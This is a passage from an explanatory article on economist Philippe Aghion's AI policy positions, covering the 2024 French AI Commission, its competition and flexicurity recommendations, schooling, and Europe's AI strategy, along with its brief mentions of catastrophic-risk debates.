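At the March hearing, Bouverot presented seven of the recommendations and left the economics to Aghion. He expected AI to raise annual growth by about one percentage point for ten years, but warned that weak competition could hinder this. In his account, computers and the internet lifted American growth in the late 1990s. The most successful companies then grew large enough to discourage new entrants, and growth slowed. Several of these companies now control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

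This argument comes straight from Aghion's theory of creative destruction, and the commission cited a 2023 paper he had co-written to support it. The commission also wanted competition authorities to consider which companies might enter a market in future, as well as which ones hold it today. It put the cost of its competition recommendation at zero, because the recommendation calls for new rules more than new money.

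Aghion also told parliament that industrial policy and competition policy should work together, although governments often treat them as opposites. He cited DARPA and BARDA, American agencies that finance defence and biomedical research, as models. For workers whose jobs disappear, he recommended Danish flexicurity, which pairs easy hiring and firing with generous unemployment benefits and retraining.

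### Risk and evaluation

The commission wrote that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity." It said that no AI could yet surpass people at every task, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. It said these prospects were hypothetical and might never be realised, but warranted "vigilance". It gave more attention to errors and bias, criminal uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries.

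The commission also found no sign that AI models made biological weapons easier to produce than a web search did, citing a RAND Corporation experiment. That evidence covered models available in 2023. The commission concluded more broadly, from the same experiment and other work, that models anyone can download posed no significant extra risk compared with closed ones.

The commission did not engage closely with the people who disagreed. It wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had warned of human extinction in spring 2023 and cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter, but that letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and had thousands of signatures. The wording the commission described, which ranks extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, comes from a separate statement by the Center for AI Safety. Hundreds of researchers and executives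 signed that statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

They were mainly concerned about future systems, so reassurance about the systems of 2024 does not address their concern. The commission expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas. It thought this would happen gradually, and much of its calm depends on that assumption. At the hearing, Aghion named two fears, mass unemployment and the concentration of power and wealth, and did not mention extinction.

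To evaluate AI, the commission wanted auditors independent of AI suppliers, common international standards and a pool of technical expertise that existing regulators could share. It opposed putting one body in charge of applying the EU's AI Act in France, because regulators of medicine, finance and other sectors would then learn less about AI. Two months earlier, the Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) had called for a dedicated French authority. The commission's approach makes sense for AI in medical devices or recruitment. It is less convincing for the most capable general-purpose models, which do not belong to any one sector, and €15 million over five years would not pay for much testing of them.

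### Objections and replies

The concern that AI companies on the commission had a conflict of interest is hard to dismiss. Mistral stood to gain from public support for open models, the tax credit on computing power and state purchases from young firms. Meta, which also released its models for download, stood to gain from the support for open models. The commission anticipated this concern, saying that members served in a personal capacity and debated their differences openly. But a majority text does not show outsiders who argued for what. However, the commission also endorsed tougher competition rules for the large cloud companies, which was not in Google's interest.

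At the hearing, Senator Sonia de La Provôté asked about harm to artists and French culture. Bouverot answered that European law already let creators refuse the use of their work, and that developers should disclose enough about their training data for creators to exercise this right. The proposed platform would let them negotiate payment, collectively if they wished. She conceded that some developers might still evade the rules.

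Senator Christine Lavarde opened the hearing by raising the strain the plan could put on public finances. Aghion argued in his opening statement that public spending was due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years anyway, so the state only had to let AI spending grow faster than other spending. He added that investment in growth would later help repay the public debt. Supporting that argument requires an estimate of what the plan itself would add to the economy. The €250–420 billion is the projected effect of AI on the French economy, and France could get part of that gain by using American software without spending the €27.4 billion.

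The deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would make sure the government carried out the plan. Bouverot suggested that the commission might review progress every six months and asked the parliamentarians for advice. Aghion called for a "national union" on AI that would outlast changes of government.

### After March 2024

The commission had asked for a new strategy by the end of June 2024. Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale on 9 June, and the prime minister changed twice before the end of the year. Macron announced the next phase of the strategy only in February 2025, and the details followed over several months, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office.

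The auditors' chronology also limits the credit due to the commission. The government announced the previous phase of its AI strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy, in late 2021 and carried out most of it from 2023. The university AI clusters belong to that phase, since their call for proposals was already open when the commission reported. A 2018 expert report by the mathematician Cédric Villani had launched the whole strategy, but the auditors found that the strategy's first phase covered only part of what he had identified.

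Macron made the announcement at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France already planned to host the summit when the commission was writing, but the report influenced what happened there. Bouverot organised the event as Macron's special envoy (Assemblée nationale, *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*, 2025). The clearest case of the report's influence is Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million from governments, philanthropists and companies. It came out of the summit's work on public-interest AI, which was led by Tisné, a member of the commission. Its purpose is similar to that of the fund the commission had proposed, though the $400 million is less than one year of that fund's budget.

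The World AI Organization was not created. About 60 countries signed a non-binding declaration at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. By then, the commission's plan was one of many for the summit. For example, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin had compared about a dozen proposals for global AI governance in a report for parliament and made five recommendations of their own for the summit.

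Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, mostly in data centres. Business France, the government's investment agency, had promoted the summit as a showcase for such investment and advertised the country's low-carbon electricity. The largest pledge, from the United Arab Emirates, was for a site of up to one gigawatt, nearly 50 times the power the commission had targeted for private computing. The commission had recommended attracting private data centres, including foreign ones, but worldwide demand for computing power more likely explains pledges of this size. The pledges also do not guarantee that the data centres will be built.

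Bpifrance, the public investment bank, said in February 2025 that it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. The commission had proposed a €10 billion fund, but it wanted most of the money to come from large companies.

The government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, ten days before the summit. It links existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the metrology laboratory, and is not a separate legal entity. This design fits the commission's preference for shared expertise over a single authority. But France had joined an international agreement on AI safety institutes in Seoul in May 2024, so it might well have set up something similar without the commission's report.

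The disputes over copyright and dependence on foreign technology were still open in the 2025–26 parliamentary session. According to Assemblée nationale records, senators were again discussing the use of creative works to train AI, and a committee of inquiry into digital dependence questioned Mensch about European autonomy. Bouverot now co-chairs the AI and Digital Council, which advises the government and has a programme running to 2027.

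## The Nobel prize and his positions on AI since 2025

On 13 October 2025, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics to Aghion, Howitt and the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Mokyr received half of the 11 million Swedish kronor, and the other two received a quarter each. The academy honoured Aghion and Howitt for their theory of growth through creative destruction, and Mokyr for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (quoted in Nominal News' *Timely Economics Nobel*).

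Mokyr asked why steady growth began only around 1800, although people had been inventing things for millennia. He argues that earlier inventors often knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to improve. Growth could continue once scientists could explain techniques, craftsmen could build what scientists described, and society tolerated the disruption. Aghion and Howitt modeled how fast an economy that already innovates will grow. Both halves of the prize deal with resistance to innovation, since people who live off an old technology have reason to block a new one.

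Aghion's prize lecture at Stockholm University on 8 December was mostly about growth theory and its history. He turned to AI in his last conclusion, saying it could create considerable growth and employment if governments adopted appropriate policies. He had just named competition, education and flexicurity as such policies. He recommended the same three in London in February 2026 and in his September address to the Shanghai conference.

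### Competition and the computing boom

"We have a competition problem in AI," Aghion said in the London lecture, according to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026). His main evidence is the American computing boom, which he had already described to the French parliament. In Shanghai, he said that productivity growth rose between 1996 and 2005 as the leading firms expanded, that fewer new firms entered from about 2000, and that growth then slowed, according to Zhao's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习* (2026).

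Aghion built a model of this sequence with Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li. Some firms in the model are more efficient than others, and any firm can sell in many markets. Computers make it cheaper to operate in many markets at once, so the efficient firms enter more of them, and productivity rises as they replace less efficient firms.

Growth later slows because innovation becomes less profitable for all firms once efficient firms are in most markets. Suppose each innovation improves a product by 10%, and an ordinary firm's costs are 5% higher than an efficient firm's. An efficient firm that displaces an ordinary one can keep about 13% of its sales as profit, but only 9% if it displaces an equally efficient firm. An ordinary firm that displaces an efficient one keeps 4.5%.

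In this model, the slowdown follows from the leaders' success, without any firm having to break the law or buy up its rivals. Breaking up the leaders would therefore also undo some of the efficiency that made the boom. In Stockholm, Aghion also relied on work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute the slowdown to knowledge spreading more slowly from leading firms to followers. Followers fall further behind and stop trying to catch up, as in Aghion's own research on the inverted U. This explanation suggests remedies such as easier access to patents and data. The term "competition policy" covers both cases, but a regulator would need to know which one it faced.

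The slowdown has several rival explanations. John Fernald, an American economist, argues that computers gave a one-off boost that had largely ended before the 2008 financial crisis. Aghion and Bunel similarly forecast that the gain from adopting AI will be temporary. The overall American start-up rate had also been falling since around 1980, before the computing boom, and some economists attribute much of that decline to slower growth in the workforce. The timing fits Aghion's account better in high technology, where the number of fast-growing young firms rose until about 2000 and then fell.

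A different explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. In his London lecture, Aghion replied that ideas are harder to find "in each field, but not overall", because new fields keep opening.

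That reply answers the chip example but not the figure for the whole economy, because concentration after 2000 can hardly have caused a decline that began in the 1930s. But a steady decline over ninety years does not explain why growth sped up in 1996 and slowed a decade later. Aghion's account is more useful for explaining that boom and bust than the long trend, though Fernald's account also explains part of the boom and bust.

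Aghion sees early signs of a repeat in the industries that supply AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, is also highly concentrated. A start-up that wants to compete with the leading AI companies may have to rent computing power from one of them.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the market for AI models, which depend on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a competitor needs. If training costs fall sharply and more companies catch up, models could become cheap and interchangeable, like generic medicines. If each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last, only the largest technology companies will be able to compete. Aghion's warning applies most directly to the second case, but it could also apply to the first if a few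 firms kept control of the cloud services and chips on which cheap models run.

### Jobs and flexicurity

In an interview for Public Sénat's *Philippe Aghion, un Nobel optimiste* (2026), Aghion presented AI as a new industrial revolution that could destroy jobs but also bring growth. He told the Shanghai conference that AI would take over some tasks and some jobs would disappear. He added that firms adopting AI would become more productive, sell more and hire more people, and that new ideas would lead to new products and companies.

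The evidence for the hiring effect comes largely from French firms. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), Aghion, Céline Antonin, Bunel and Xavier Jaravel followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015. Firms that are already growing tend to buy more machines, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they looked at changes in productivity among foreign makers of industrial equipment. When a supplier improved, the French firms that already bought from it had a reason to automate that was unrelated to their own prospects.

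They estimated that a firm that automated 10% more increased its employment by 2.8%, its sales by 3.7% and its profits by 7.8%, and cut its prices by 0.5%. Employment rose even among unskilled industrial workers. The AI Commission's smaller comparison of French firms pointed in the same direction, but lacked an equivalent method for separating cause from effect.

Such firms may still be growing at their rivals' expense, as the commission acknowledged. If adopters employ a fifth of the workforce and grow by 5%, while everyone else shrinks by 2%, total employment falls by 0.6%. Aghion and his co-authors tried to account for this by studying whole industries. Employment rose with automation there too, but the increase was significant only in industries that face international competition. Some of the new French jobs therefore probably replaced jobs in other countries.

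Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo reached a more pessimistic conclusion from French data in the same year. Among 55,390 manufacturers, they identified 598 that had adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. They grew, but their competitors shrank by more, so robot adoption was associated with lower overall employment. Both teams found that firms that automate grow, but they disagree about the effect on total employment, partly because robots are a much narrower category than industrial equipment.

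Neither study can show what AI will do to employment across an economy. Manufacturers compete with foreign firms and can expand by exporting, which a local accountancy practice or a town hall mostly cannot do. The machines studied also took over only particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Although the studies are good evidence that a firm can automate without cutting staff, they are weak evidence that a country will keep its jobs if every firm adopts AI at once.

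Aghion's answer to the risk is flexicurity, the Danish system he had already recommended in 2024. Danes who lose their jobs and belong to an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. The system protects workers' incomes rather than their jobs, so that creative destruction can continue.

His case for it rests partly on health and well-being. In a 2016 study of American metropolitan areas, he, Akcigit, Angus Deaton and Alexandra Roulet found that job destruction did less harm to people's reported well-being in states with more generous unemployment insurance. Roulet found separately that Danes who lost their jobs when a workplace closed suffered little damage to their health. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter had found that long-serving men died at rates 50–100% higher than expected in the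 year after they lost their jobs. Those men lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Aghion wants to combine American innovation with European social protection, and he doesn't think a country must choose between them. His lecture slides put the poverty rate at 17.8% in the United States, 8.1% in France and 5.8% in Denmark. Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier have argued that the world as a whole does face this choice. In their model, countries with generous welfare states can prosper because a more unequal country advances the technological frontier and they adopt its inventions. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc raised a more practical concern, that generous benefits work best where few people are willing to claim them dishonestly. Attitudes to such claims differ between Denmark and France.

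AI poses a harder problem for flexicurity, which is designed to move people from old jobs to new ones. That suits a period in which AI eliminates some occupations while others grow. But if AI became able to do the new jobs as quickly as people could retrain for them, many people would rely on unemployment pay long term, at a cost the Danish system was not designed to cover.

### Schools

In the Shanghai address, Aghion asked schools to keep part of learning free of AI so that pupils learn to read, calculate and think for themselves. He also wanted schools to screen the AI tools pupils use and teach pupils about the risks. He warned that without such limits, a whole generation might be unable to do arithmetic on its own or concentrate on a book. Zhao also reports that Aghion thinks schools should above all teach people how to learn, and that manual work and soft skills need to be valued more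 than ever.

An experiment in a Turkish secondary school supports both parts of the proposal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. The experiment covered only a few sessions in one subject, so it is weak evidence about a whole generation, but it suggests that the choice of tool matters as much as the amount of use.

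Aghion also values education as a source of inventors. He often mentions the "lost Einsteins", talented children who never become inventors because of their background. In the American study behind the phrase, children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Aghion argues that better schools would therefore increase innovation and social mobility.

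### Europe

"In the US, you have creative destruction, you have new firms coming in," Aghion said at the LSE. "In Europe, you have the same incumbents." He blamed risk aversion, fragmented regulation and the lack of a truly integrated market for services and capital. In Shanghai, he said Europe was behind the United States in frontier innovation and was now falling behind China too.

He also made this argument in Brussels on 16 November 2026. According to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026), he urged the EU to encourage new companies in the AI market, ease its restrictions on state aid and give workers more protection against technological disruption.

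State aid is the most contentious of these. EU law generally forbids governments to subsidise companies in ways that distort competition, though the European Commission can approve exceptions. When it relaxed the rules after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany and France accounted for about three-quarters of the aid it approved. Looser rules for AI could likewise favour firms in countries that can afford to help them. They could also favour large existing companies, which governments often find easier to subsidise than companies that have yet to be founded.

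Aghion has evidence that subsidies need not protect incumbents. In a 2015 study of Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007, he and five co-authors found that subsidies and tax breaks raised productivity growth when they went to competitive industries or to many firms within an industry. The finding supports looser rules only if they also require governments to spread the money, which is a demanding requirement for a political decision about national champions.

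Two months before the speech, a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). It is about AI powerful enough to change society as much as an industrial revolution. Its three pillars are access to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time), economic strength and safety. It discusses building a European frontier system but focuses on guaranteed access to foreign ones, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

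Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the strategy's target is 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the world total will keep growing in the meantime. If it quadrupled, Europe would need twelve times its current capacity. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts and convened the strategy's senior advisers, put the requirement at 45 gigawatts of extra power and about €1.3 trillion of investment. That investment is almost fifty times the cost of everything the French AI Commission proposed in 2024.

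Schnitzer conceded that European companies could not raise such a sum alone, and trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that she called for more foreign investment. Data centres built with foreign money would still be on European soil, where European law applies. But the investment would reduce dependence less if it came from the same American companies that supply the models.

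The strategy proposes that an alliance of willing member states use Europe's strengths in the supply chain to secure access to those models. The main one is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI* warns that geopolitical sensitivities limit how far Europe can use this leverage. Withholding ASML's machines would also hurt the chipmakers that European data centres depend on. An access agreement therefore has to offer foreign partners something they want to keep receiving. That might eventually be testing and safety technology, in which the strategy proposes that Europe lead the world.

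The strategy opens with dangers Europe shares with the rest of the world: cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI, and loss of control over AI systems. It then warns that even if the world avoids these, the wealth and power from AI will by default concentrate outside Europe. It makes more than 40 recommendations, including protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and bringing leading AI experts into the EU's institutions. Its warnings go well beyond the French commission's 2024 view that threats to humanity's existence were hypothetical.

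Aghion sat on the Senior Expert Council for *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. The council reviewed drafts and gave strategic advice, and its members from outside industry shared the lead on questions of content with the researchers who did most of the drafting. An editor settled disagreements. The strategy is not a consensus document, and it states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsing all of it. The council also included Acemoglu, who expects AI to do very little for growth over the next decade, and Yoshua Bengio, who has signed a warning about human extinction, so membership is weak evidence of any one person's opinions.

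The strategy also leaves out several subjects on which Aghion has taken a position, including education, the spread of AI through the economy and the distribution of its gains. At the launch, he said that the whole Union must multiply its efforts tenfold because AI would determine everyone's future.

### Catastrophic risk and regulation

Aghion has said little publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or pausing development. On the weekend before the strategy appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Aghion's launch comment, as quoted by trend, concerns Europe's effort and does not address their proposal. That omission is not evidence that he supports or opposes it.

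Aghion has been much more specific about regulating markets and classrooms. He wants competition authorities to keep the AI market open to new firms, and he wants schools to decide which AI tools children may use and when. His proposals since 2024 have mostly addressed the two fears he raised with the French parliament, unemployment and concentrated power.
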